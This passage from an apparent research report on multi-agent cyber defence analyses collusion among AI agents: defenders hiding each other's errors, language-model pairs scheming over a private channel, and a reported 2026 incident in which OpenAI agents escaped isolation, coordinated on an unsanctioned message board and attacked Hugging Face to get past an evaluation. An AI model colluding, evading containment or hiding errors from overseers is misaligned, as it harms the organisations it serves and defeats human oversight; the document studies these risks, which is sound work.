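be the probability that an intruder is there and the message arrives. The probability that no intruder is there and the message still arrives is 0.9*c*. After the message, the probability of an intruder is therefore

*t* ÷ (*t* + 0.9*c*).

This probability is 90% when *c* is 1% and 64% when *c* is 5%. When *c* is above about 11%, it falls below 44% and the defender should ignore the message.

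A learned defender doesn't make this calculation. If all its teammates were honest in training, it learned to respond as if *c* were zero. A compromised teammate could then keep the route closed by repeating the warning. At the 2 points per step assumed in that example, 100 steps of needless blocking would lose 200 points, slightly more than KEEP loses in an average episode against the standard attacker. A compromised defender that withheld warnings would be harder to notice, because its teammates normally receive none.

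Disturbed messages do more harm to teams that depend more on them. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) reports that disturbing the messages to just one agent can expose weaknesses in a team's communication. In CAGE 4, a team could probably ignore messages without losing much. Singh and colleagues had defenders warn each other about machines that had contacted their decoys, using three bits for the zone and four for the machine. The benefit was small, partly because phishing and stealthy scans got past the decoys and false alerts were common.

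#### Limiting the damage

Designers can limit what a message can trigger. Under the rules of Contractor's restricted tests, a false warning by itself could have caused an unnecessary analysis, with a half-point penalty, but not a restore. This follows from the rules, as Contractor didn't test false messages.

Defenders can also check each other's reports if their messages cover teammates' areas as well as their own, as in the code by Castro and colleagues. If one defender reports that its zone is clean while two others report attacks coming from it, the team has reason to doubt the first report. This works only once the intruder has begun to reach other zones.

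*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) considers a harder case, in which an attacker can change some messages in any way and the receiver doesn't know which. It proposes a defence with a mathematical guarantee. A simple way to limit the influence of one false message is to make the same decision several times, each time using only some of the messages, and take the most common answer. A CAGE 4 defender with four teammates could decide once for each message, so that three honest senders would outvote a compromised one. But voting needs defenders whose views overlap. In CAGE 4, only one defender watches each zone, so a true warning also usually comes from a single sender, and the vote would discard it too.

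Removing a suspect teammate is a more drastic response. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (2019) gives an invented timeline in which a defender can't reach its command node and asks two peers for information. One reply makes it suspicious, so it judges that peer to be compromised and quarantines or destroys the peer's software 28 seconds into the incident. Such speed is useful, but a defender with this power could do serious harm if it was wrong. An attacker who controlled the defender could also use it to remove honest ones. Requiring agreement from a second peer, or from a person if one can be reached, would make it harder to remove an honest defender but would slow the response.

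Zhang and colleagues build disagreement into each decision instead. One policy proposes actions against the threat. A second, more cautious policy is rewarded most for opposing disruptive actions that the evidence doesn't justify, and penalised for letting a false alarm pass. A map learned from past data also sets which investigative steps must come before which responses, so neither policy can isolate a machine before collecting the required evidence. A case goes to a person if the two policies disagree strongly or if the decision scores too low on an overall measure of how well the evidence supports it.

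On a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, this system wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless activity, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. It caught 96.1% of attacks. Its reported 99.7% precision is less informative because it implies that about 86% of the test cases were attacks. If only one case in fifty were an attack, as in the earlier SOC examples, nearly half of the system's alarms would be false.

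The dataset also can't show how a real network would respond to the system's actions. Because both policies use the same monitoring data, a convincing enough deception would fool both. An attacker who could only make the policies disagree could still send case after case to the analysts, causing the alert fatigue that automation was supposed to relieve.

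## When does coordination between defenders become collusion?

The two defenders that fought over a firewall route did damage, but both were trying to protect the network. In collusion, some defenders work together against that purpose. Collusion is hard to tell from clumsy coordination from the outside, because both can leave much the same logs. The definitions below come from game theory and from work on AI agents outside security, so applying them to defenders takes some interpretation.

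### Measuring collusion by lost value

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, define collusion for a team that makes one joint decision. Each agent controls some of the choices, and a function *F*ₙ gives the value of all the choices together to the organisation. Let *x*ₙ be the team's choices in normal operation. A coalition *S* of at least two agents then makes different choices, *x*_S, while the other agents keep to baseline choices, *x*_rest. For any Δ above zero, the coalition is Δ-collusive if

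*F*ₙ(*x*ₙ) − *F*ₙ(*x*_S, *x*_rest) ≥ Δ.

In theory, *x*ₙ is the best possible set of choices. In practice that set is usually unknown, so Nakamura and colleagues instead use the choices the team makes when no agents are colluding.

Suppose two defenders triage alerts, and each can see when the other has wrongly closed one. If both report these errors, their work is worth 10 units to the organisation. If both keep quiet, it is worth 4. Their silence is therefore collusive to degree Δ = 10 − 4 = 6. Nakamura and colleagues scale their measurements by the largest possible Δ, which is the gap between the best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome here were worth 0, the silence would cause 60% of the largest possible loss.

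A colluding agent may still care about the organisation's objective to some extent. Nakamura and colleagues describe this with a weight λ between the intended objective *F*ₙ and a hidden one, *F*_c. The agent behaves as if it were maximising

(1 − λ) *F*ₙ + λ *F*_c.

At λ = 0 it is fully cooperative, and at λ = 1 it ignores the organisation's objective. Suppose the hidden objective is the pair's combined performance score, which is 6 if both keep quiet and 2 if both report. If they choose between only these two plans, they compare

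4(1 − λ) + 6λ for silence and 10(1 − λ) + 2λ for reporting,

so they keep quiet when λ is above 0.6. If the organisation doubled all the performance scores, they would keep quiet at any λ above about 0.43. A value of λ therefore means little unless the two objectives use comparable units.

Auditors use λ to describe how strongly something pulls language-model agents away from their task. The agents don't calculate it themselves. Nakamura and colleagues separate the λ that the agents' instructions specify from the λ that their behaviour implies. They call it unprompted collusion when the instructions are fully cooperative but the behaviour isn't, and attempted collusion when the instructions encourage collusion but the behaviour shows almost none. An attempt may fail, for example, because the agents coordinated badly or had no way to carry out their plan.

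### What a fall in value leaves out

The formula doesn't test whether anybody coordinated. The two defenders in the firewall example lowered the value of their work, so they were a coalition by the formula alone, although neither had a hidden goal. Nakamura and colleagues require coordination in their verbal definition, but they infer collusion from behaviour rather than intent. They also assume that the auditor already knows which agents belong to the coalition, which a SOC investigating a bad week would have to work out.

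Chance can also lower the value. Rice and colleagues reran KEEP and found that luck affects a CAGE 4 score a lot, so a 50-point drop in one episode would be very weak evidence of collusion. An auditor would need many episodes to detect a Δ of that size.

Delays make the comparison harder still. Nakamura and colleagues studied a single joint decision so that they could directly calculate what would have happened if the coalition had chosen differently. On a network, the attacker and the other defenders react to each choice before its full effect is clear, so the auditor would have to rerun the incident in a simulator and trust the result.

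The formula can also miss collusion that causes no measured loss. Two defenders might agree to take the easy alerts and leave the hard ones to a third. If the team still handles every alert just as well, Δ is zero. To allow for this, Nakamura and colleagues replace *F*ₙ with other measures, including how much better the coalition's members do than everyone else. The formula also holds the other agents at their baseline choices, so, read strictly, it leaves out any damage the coalition does by misleading them.

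*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents as colluding when they coordinate to get round safety constraints that apply to each of them individually. This description doesn't refer to value, so two defenders that approved each other's restores to satisfy a two-agent rule would be colluding even if every restore turned out to be right. It seems a sensible addition for security work, where an organisation wants to know, before the first damaging mistake, that a control has stopped working.

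#### Who gains, and who talked to whom

An earlier definition by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, compares two joint policies. The second is weakly collusive relative to the first if every colluder's expected reward is higher under it and every victim's is lower. It is strongly collusive if both joint policies are also Nash equilibria, meaning no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The definition does not require secrecy, because the victims lose just as much when the colluders act openly.

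Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that defining collusion by agents' rewards requires a known reward for every agent. Language models may have no consistent preferences that could serve as a reward. The victim may also be outside the group of agents. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack harmed Hugging Face but left no agent worse off.

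Rose and colleagues propose a test for collusion with three conditions. The group's members must have communicated, either directly, through other agents or by observing each other's past actions. They must have taken actions that the operator regards as harmful, and they would not have taken those actions without communicating. Checking the last condition means rerunning the case with a message removed, which often isn't possible, so their working definition requires only a correlation between the communication and the harmful actions.

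CAGE 4 teammates can exchange messages at every step, so they nearly always meet the first condition. If two of them took down both copies of a service because of the same false alert, the weaker test could easily class the accident as collusion.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three categories, based on how far the agents' objectives agree and whether anyone wanted them to cooperate. The table applies these categories to a pair of defenders.

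| Failure | Objectives | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | The defenders fail to cooperate | One blocks a route that the other needs for a restore |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | The defenders fail to cooperate | Each sets the firewall to suit its own zone's score, and both zones lose service |
| Collusion | Usually different, sometimes the same | The defenders cooperate where the organisation didn't want them to | Both keep quiet about each other's errors |

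Agents have "the same" objective here only if they rank every outcome identically, as teammates do when they can only win or lose together. Two defenders that each try to close the most alerts have objectives that sound the same, but one can gain while the other loses. Hammond and colleagues call such objectives symmetric. A SOC that gave every defender the same scoring rule could easily overlook this difference.

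The categories are useful because the failures call for different responses. Defenders that miscoordinate usually need to share more information, while defenders that collude may already be sharing too much. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other. But conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because greater skill helps them pursue objectives that are at odds with the desired outcome.

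An organisation wants its defence agents to cooperate on some tasks but not on others. For example, it wants two defenders to work together on an intrusion and then to judge each other's work independently. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that many proposals for keeping AI systems safe use one system to check another, and that these proposals fail if the two systems cooperate.

### Does a shared reward rule collusion out?

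There is a simple argument that a shared reward rules out collusion against teammates. All agents in a Dec-POMDP team receive the same reward, so if three of five defenders adopt a new joint policy that raises their expected total from −200 to −150, the expected total of the other two rises by the same amount. In Foxabbott and colleagues' terms, a coalition therefore cannot have victims inside the team.

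The argument holds only if the agents' rewards always agree. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a wider class, no-conflict games, in which all the agents have the same most-preferred joint policies but may rank the others differently. No subset of agents can do better once the team reaches one of these most-preferred policies, but if the team is stuck on a worse one, some agents may be able to gain while others lose.

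The argument holds for CAGE 4 defenders that train only on the team's score. Whether it also holds for a real deployment depends on where the defenders' objectives come from and what the reward measures.

An organisation might measure each defender separately, perhaps to decide which ones to keep. If training or selection uses those measurements, the defenders no longer have a shared reward. This could happen gradually, for example if a team starts with one reward and its owners then update the defenders that closed the fewest alerts until they close more.

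Products from different vendors are even less likely to share a reward, since each vendor trains its own product and may not disclose how. Miscoordination is probably the more immediate danger there. Hammond and colleagues tested pairs of language models that had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. With general-purpose models, 2 of 40 simulations failed. When one model had learned American driving conventions and the other Indian ones, 31 of 40 failed, although both models had the same aim. Defenders from two vendors could similarly clash over which of them may close a firewall route. They might also find it harder to reach an unspoken agreement to collude.

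A defender's real goal may also differ from the reward it trained on, either because an attacker has taken it over or because training produced a goal that nobody intended. One such defender isn't a coalition, and a teammate that believes its false warnings isn't colluding with it, because the teammate still pursues the intended objective. If an attacker controls two defenders and has one vouch for the other, the pair meets Nakamura and colleagues' definition, but the organisation should still treat the incident as a break-in first.

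The argument often doesn't apply to language-model agents, because an agent that follows a prompt receives no reward while it works. Telling five agents that they are one team gives them a shared instruction, but researchers have to test whether they behave as though they had a shared reward.

The remaining assumption is that the reward measures what the organisation wants. If it doesn't, the whole team can earn high rewards while harming the organisation. Hammond and colleagues count it as collusion when agents with compatible interests cooperate in ways nobody wanted. The pre-blocking that the truck convoy's defenders learned comes close to this. The earlier example of two defenders that can report each other's errors shows most clearly how much a faulty shared reward matters.

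### When silence pays

Suppose the organisation scores two defenders, A and B, on the alerts they close. In every round, each earns 3 points for closing alerts but closes a few wrongly. A defender earns 2 more points for reporting the other's errors and loses 4 if its own errors are reported, but no score can fall below zero. The table gives A's score followed by B's.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
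|---|---|---|
| A reports | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| A stays silent | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

In a single round, reporting is always better for A. A scores 5 instead of 3 if B stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if B reports. The same holds for B, so both report and the organisation gets the full value of 10. Scoring agents separately is therefore not enough to make them collude if they meet only once.

If they meet repeatedly, each can make its silence depend on the other's. Suppose each stays silent until the other reports, and from then on reports in every round. Let δ be the discount factor from one round to the next, which can also stand for the chance that the two will still be working together. Staying silent for ever is worth

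3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ).

Breaking the silence earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Silence is at least as good when

3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ),

which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9, silence is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14. The organisation's value meanwhile falls from 10 to 4, so Δ is 6 in every round.

The silence is strongly collusive if we count the organisation as a player and δ is at least 0.5, because reporting in every round is also an equilibrium. A high δ therefore makes silence possible but not certain. Two learning defenders that began by reporting would each lose points by trying silence alone, and they might never discover that they would both score higher by trying it together.

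Two defenders can collude just by observing each other's actions, without sending messages. Economists call this tacit collusion, and pricing algorithms have learned a version of it in simulated markets. It meets Rose and colleagues' first condition because they count observing past actions as communication.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that help collusion last among people and companies: a few participants deal with each other repeatedly, outsiders can't easily join, members can detect and punish cheating, and outside monitoring is weak. A fixed team of five defenders with access to each other's logs would meet most of these conditions.

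In the example, slower detection makes silence harder to sustain. If B needs two rounds to discover that A has reported it, A earns 5 points twice before B retaliates, and silence holds only when δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ is at least about 0.71. With a three-round delay, the threshold is about 0.79. Silence also becomes fragile if both defenders know when their work together will end. Reporting is better in the last round, so staying silent in the round before it can't secure any future silence, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Learned defenders don't necessarily reason this way, so a fixed end date is weak protection against collusion.

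The incentive to stay silent also depends on who built the defenders. If they come from rival vendors and exposing a competitor's errors is worth 10 points instead of 5, silence requires a δ of at least 7/9, or about 0.78. If one vendor built both and trained them on their combined score, silence is best even in a single round, because the total is 6 when both stay silent, 5 when one reports and 2 when both do.

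Pooling the two scores to encourage teamwork would create the same incentive. It would also remove the short-term reason each defender has to expose the other when they are scored separately. A shared reward prevents members from gaining at each other's expense, but if it omits undiscovered errors, it can leave the organisation worse off.

Whether to call the pooled case collusion depends on whether *F*ₙ measures the organisation's real value or the written reward. With the real value, Δ is 6. With the written reward, silence raises the total from 2 to 6, so nothing has gone wrong by that measure. It seems more useful to call this a faulty reward, because the defenders are doing what their owners trained them to do, and punishing a supposed coalition would not fix the reward.

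### Hard cases

#### A private channel

Two defenders may have good reasons to exchange messages that the rest of the team can't read. If an intruder might control a teammate, the two shouldn't announce which machine they are about to restore. A separate channel can also spare other defenders messages they don't need.

A private channel alone therefore isn't collusion under any of the definitions above. The pair could use it to time two restores so that a service stays online, which helps the organisation and harms nobody, or to agree on which errors to hide, which harms the organisation. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these uses apart the boundary problem, and knowing who has access to the channel isn't enough to solve it.

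A private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more capacity to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't fully separate the two. If a pair does unusually well after getting such a channel, the extra capacity alone may explain it. A fairer comparison would give the same pair an equally large channel that everyone could read.

#### Two copies of one model

Suppose a model wrongly dismisses 10% of real attacks, and an organisation has two copies check every alert. If their mistakes were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both copies, but this could rise to nearly 10% if they misread the same evidence in the same way. The organisation would see two defenders repeatedly agreeing to close alerts they should have escalated.

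The copies haven't coordinated, even though this looks suspicious. Hammond and colleagues note that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. The organisation can find out which it is by hiding each copy's verdict from the other and repeating the check. If they still miss the same attacks, their shared training is enough to explain it, and the second copy is a much less independent check than the organisation thought.

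The problem is harder if each copy takes the similarity into account. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-copy should expect it to make the same choice. In the reporting example, a defender certain of this would compare 3 points for joint silence with 1 for joint reporting, and would stay silent even in a single round. If it thinks the other will match its choice with probability *m*, it expects 3*m* points from silence and 5 − 4*m* from reporting, so silence has the higher expected score when *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

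Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but an agent could follow it even if it isn't. The two copies would then cooperate against the organisation without exchanging messages or sharing any history. Rose and colleagues' test requires communication, so it would exclude this case, but Hammond and colleagues' broader idea of unwanted cooperation would include it. The broader idea fits better here because the copy stays silent based on what it expects the other to do, whereas a copy that misreads a script would make the same mistake if it worked alone.

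#### A reviewer that always approves

Suppose a response agent submits 200 proposals in a month, and a reviewing agent approves all of them, including 10 that cause outages. If the reviewer normally had an 80% chance of catching each faulty proposal, independent of the others, it would miss all ten about once in ten million times. Bad luck is therefore not a plausible explanation, but carelessness still is. The reviewer may have vague instructions or see too little evidence to object to anything.

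The condition that Rose and colleagues had to drop would help most here. If the reviewer approves whatever any agent sends, no message from the response agent caused the approvals, and the two aren't colluding. The weaker test that Rose and colleagues used could still flag them, because the two agents communicated and harm followed. Approvals that depend on the sender would be more worrying. If the reviewer passed all ten of the response agent's faulty proposals but rejected eight of ten similar ones from other agents, its owners would have to explain the difference. The cause could be collusion, or it could be that both agents run on the same model and the reviewer is more likely to approve reasoning like its own.

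The loss, Δ, should be measured against operation with a reviewer that works. If the reviewer has approved everything since the organisation installed it, last month's logs can't provide that baseline. Normal operation already includes the outages, so comparing against it gives a Δ of zero.

The arrangement can also get worse without anyone planning it. If the response agent learns from experience, and careless proposals get the same approval as careful ones, it may stop checking for side effects. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research on collective risks which found that correlated failures, and even collusion among overseers, can arise while each agent complies with its own local rules. The reviewer might follow its instructions in all 200 cases, so an audit of each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

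## Has collusion been observed among AI agents?

Researchers have observed unwanted cooperation among AI agents, but none of the studies of defenders described so far reports a case of it. Pricing agents in simulated markets have learned to keep prices high. Language-model agents have discussed favouring each other after researchers gave them a private channel. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack that went against the goals of their assigned tasks. Whether each of these counts as collusion depends partly on how collusion is defined.

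### Agents that learned to keep prices high

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two competing firms and let a Q-learning agent set each firm's price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the experiment and tested the original paper's explanation of its results.

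In each period, both agents choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each agent sees only the two prices from the previous period, so it has 15 × 15 = 225 situations to learn about. The agents exchange no messages, and each learns only from its own firm's profit. If the firms charge *p*_A and *p*_B, firm A sells

*q*_A = exp((2 − *p*_A)/0.25) ÷ [exp((2 − *p*_A)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*_B)/0.25) + 1]

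and, since each unit costs 1 to make, earns (*p*_A − 1) × *q*_A. The table gives the profits this formula implies at a few prices.

| Prices | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 (competitive price) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| A cuts to 1.60, B stays at 1.775 | 0.353 | 0.227 |
| Both charge 1.925 (monopoly price) | 0.337 | 0.337 |

At the competitive price, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. At 1.775, A can earn about 10% more for one period by undercutting B. But if the cut leads to even one period of both firms charging the competitive price, A loses 0.099, about three times what it gained. High prices can therefore last as long as each firm's agent responds to a cut with one of its own, for the same reason that the two defenders in the earlier reporting example can stay silent.

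Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents for two million steps each. On average, prices settled at about 1.775, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The researchers then repeated Calvano and colleagues' main test, which forces one agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. The cut initially raised the price-cutting agent's profit by an average of 0.035 but lowered it by 0.208 afterwards, and it reduced that agent's overall profit in 92% of pairs.

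Calvano and colleagues interpreted this pattern as learned punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes the same interpretation, that the agents learn to collude by threatening each other with lower prices.

### Punishment or routine?

To test that reading, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the agents from learning further and examined their finished policies. When they forced one agent to raise its price instead of cutting it, the other still lowered its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. A price rise is an odd thing to punish if the aim is to discourage undercutting, though a rule could in principle punish any price change.

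A stronger test paired each agent with a program that charged a high price until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price permanently. An agent that had learned to avoid punishment should not have undercut the program, but 77% of the agents did so within four periods.

The researchers also calculated the most profitable plan against each agent's usual partner. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the agent's actual policy. A single price cut followed by a return to the old routine didn't increase profit, but a longer, better-planned deviation usually did. The agents never found these deviations because their random exploration had faded during training. In 914 pairs, each of the 225 possible situations led back to the same routine, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

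The routine depended on the two agents having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different training runs, prices fell to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse when they switched the agents' partners, but they let the agents keep learning, and coordination partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

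These results weaken the punishment explanation. Buyers would pay the high prices either way, but some economists would no longer call this collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites Harrington's view that collusion should be identified by strategies that reward and punish, not by high prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the term for any prices above the competitive level.

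The challenge also covers only one simple learning method in one simulated market. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster, and that in some runs each agent's strategy was a best response to the other's, so neither would gain by deviating.

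Some evidence also comes from real markets. *Learning to Charge More* cites a study in which pricing software raised petrol stations' margins only where they had competitors. If the software had just predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. But this doesn't show that the stations' software learned as Calvano and colleagues' agents did. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices.

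### Would defenders meet the same conditions?

Each pricing agent earns its own profit, and customers pay for the high prices. CAGE 4 lacks this most important condition because its defenders share one reward, so a pair has nothing to gain at a teammate's expense. Two defenders with separate scores, as in the reporting example, are a closer match, but they would harm their own organisation by hiding each other's errors, whereas a firm benefits when its agent keeps prices high.

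To collude, pricing agents also need to see what their rivals do. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of this research, reports that Calvano and colleagues' agents learned to compete if they couldn't observe each other's prices or gave too little weight to future profits. Defenders that can read each other's logs and work together for months could meet both conditions for collusion. CAGE 4 defenders mostly couldn't meet them, since each sees only its own area and short messages from its teammates.

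Larger groups make high prices harder to sustain. The review describes a 2021 study by Hettich in which profits fell quickly as the number of firms grew, though they were still slightly above the competitive level with ten firms. Having more choices has a similar effect. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 200, average prices fell from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly price. Most CAGE 4 defenders have more than 80 actions and far more than 225 situations to learn about. But they use neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. The researchers leave open whether their findings extend to such agents.

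How much the agents experiment also matters. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports a study in which Q-learning agents did not collude if they explored enough. Defenders such as KEEP still draw their actions at random after training, so they are less likely to settle into a routine that lasts only because neither agent tries anything else. This randomness would give little protection where silence really is each defender's best response, and it might even help two defenders discover that silence benefits them.

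Training together is the condition that carries over most clearly to cyber defence. Defensive agents that learn their behaviour usually train as a fixed group and then work with the same teammates, as the pricing pairs did. That helps them coordinate, but it could also let them settle into a harmful routine that no single member would bring to another team.

### Nineteen language models and a private channel

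Language-model agents can propose a routine in a sentence instead of developing one over millions of steps. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether they do so without being asked.

In the main task, six agents divide up software work. Each agent represents an engineer with their own skills and limited hours. The agents discuss the options, then each claims one task or skips. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tasks claimed. It falls with each duplicate claim and with the effort the tasks take, which is greater for a poorly matched engineer.

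The researchers ran 19 models on the same ten problems, with and without a private channel between two of the six agents. They chose the pair at random, described the channel neutrally and gave all six agents the same cooperative instructions in both versions, so any collusion would be unprompted.

They measured actions by calculating how far each agent fell short of the best reward it could have earned, given what the others chose. The coalition advantage is the average shortfall of the other four agents minus the pair's average shortfall. If the pair falls short by 1 point each and the others by an average of 3, the advantage is 2. They measured words by having a separate language model rate the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion, tampering with others' decisions, and persuasion or deception.

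The table gives the average change after the pair received a private channel.

| | Change in words (judge score) | 95% interval | Change in actions (coalition advantage) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 models, 10 problems each | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 50 problems | +0.13 | −0.01 to 0.26 | +2.18 | 0.07 to 4.30 |

Across the 19 models, the channel clearly changed what the agents wrote, but its effect on what they did could easily be chance. Eleven models gained some coalition advantage. Even if the channel had no effect, eleven or more would gain by luck about one time in three. Judge scores for the agents' writing rose on average, but the rise was clear in only two models and small in most.

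GPT-4.1-mini's results are the best evidence of unprompted collusion in actions. But Nakamura and colleagues tested the model further because it had already shown a large advantage, and they call the result exploratory. If the 50 problems include the original ten, any luck that helped the model get selected also raises its final average.

#### Plans that agents didn't carry out

Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then choose ordinary actions. They compared six models and found this pattern in two, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini showed signs of collusion in both words and actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini showed them only in actions, which the researchers call hidden collusion. Words and actions therefore didn't match in four of the six models. Across all 19 models, those whose messages became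 more suspicious didn't tend to gain more advantage. The correlation was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

Some plans may fail because agents are bad at carrying them out. The researchers told Kimi-K2-Instruct agents to collude and let them choose their tasks first, but the agents passed over better tasks and gained little. Telling the pair to deceive the other agents also gave them a smaller advantage than simply telling them to maximise their combined reward.

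The resources an agent controls can matter more than its plans. In a second task, agents run hospital departments, and one agent distributes supplies to all the others. When researchers instructed coalitions to collude, those that included the supplier reliably achieved their aims, while those without it often failed. On a computer network, a colluding defender that controls a firewall between zones would be more dangerous than one that can only analyse its own machines.

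The agents' ability to collude may also depend on the model, in a mildly reassuring way. Larger models tended to gain less from an unprompted channel, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage on all three of the study's tasks.

#### An exchange that could be ordinary teamwork

One of the paper's examples shows why the judge scores need careful interpretation. Two Kimi-K2-Instruct agents, Zelda and Lennie, share a private channel. A third agent, Francesco, has announced that he will write the code for a task, and a fourth, Jenise, will test it. Zelda tells Lennie that she will claim the coding herself because "it maximizes our coalition value", and that this should prompt Francesco to switch to testing. She later reports that she claimed it "with better costs than Francesco".

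Nakamura and colleagues classify this as scheming. But the agents' job was to give each task to whoever could do it at the lowest cost. If the coding costs Zelda 2 points and Francesco 4, and all other costs stay the same, moving it from Francesco to Zelda improves the team's score by 2. Two human colleagues might have the same conversation before suggesting a better division of work to everyone else.

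Some details look more like collusion. Zelda refers to the pair's value rather than the team's and plans how to move Francesco without discussing it with him. Jenise had also already claimed the testing, so the plan could create a duplicate claim or force her to move too. The message alone isn't enough to tell whether this was collusion, but comparing the team's score under the original division of tasks with its score under Zelda's would help.

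The second example in the same figure is weaker evidence of unprompted collusion. An agent persuades a colleague to take a demanding task, which frees a less demanding one for another agent. In this version of the experiment, the researchers had told the pair that they belonged to a secret coalition, which gave them a reason to persuade others even though nobody had told them to.

The judge's scoring guide also lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so adding a private channel could raise the score even if the pair used it innocently. Nakamura and colleagues checked the judge against three people who rated 36 conversations, and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This shows that people and the judge recognise similar signs, but doesn't establish that those signs indicate harm. A smaller judge model gave lower scores and found less unprompted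 collusion.

The experiment gives good evidence that a private channel changes how agents talk, but much weaker evidence that it leads them to act against the team. The researchers also created the channel themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents would set one up on their own.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents communicated without permission in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several of its models on cybersecurity tasks, with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI, the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

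Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated OpenAI agents' behaviour for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. According to METR's figures, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them directly attacked Hugging Face. The agents were trying to find a way past the evaluation.

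This is much stronger evidence of coordinated action than the private-channel experiment, because the agents delegated work to each other and the result was a real break-in. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents described "sacrificing" themselves for the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it should obey the collective. It then tried to delay, but others apparently persuaded it to attempt an experiment that would make it fail its own task. This behaviour is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to pass its own test, although an agent's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of why it acted.

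Wijk and colleagues spent only six days in total working at OpenAI. There were far too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, to search them. They did not notice the model lying about what it found, but they weren't confident that they would have detected it if it had. The scale of the attack is therefore better established than the reasons behind it.

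#### Was it collusion?

The definitions from the previous section give different answers:

- The incident fits Nakamura and colleagues' verbal definition, since OpenAI says that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But their formula doesn't apply easily, because it needs one joint objective, and the agents were taking tests rather than working as a team.
- It also passes Rose and colleagues' weaker test. The condition they dropped, that the harm depended on the communication, is plausible given how the agents divided the work but harder to prove.
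- It doesn't meet Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, because the victim was not one of the agents.
- It counts as unwanted cooperation in Hammond and colleagues' broader sense.

The incident seems to count as collusion in the broad sense, but it is less clear that the agents formed a coalition with its own hidden goal. Many of them might have tried to cheat the evaluation alone, and the message board let them share the effort. For a security team, this distinction matters less than the fact that agents can coordinate through a channel nobody meant them to have.

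The agents were not defenders, and a SOC would normally give its agents narrower tools and stronger safeguards. But if a program scores defensive agents on the alerts they close, they too could gain by learning how the scoring works and sharing what they find.

### The evidence on defenders

None of the defender studies described in earlier sections reports collusion, in a simulator or on a working network. This is weak evidence about how likely collusion is, because the studies mostly measured scores, restores and detection rates. An average score would be unlikely to reveal two defenders that covered for each other in a few episodes.

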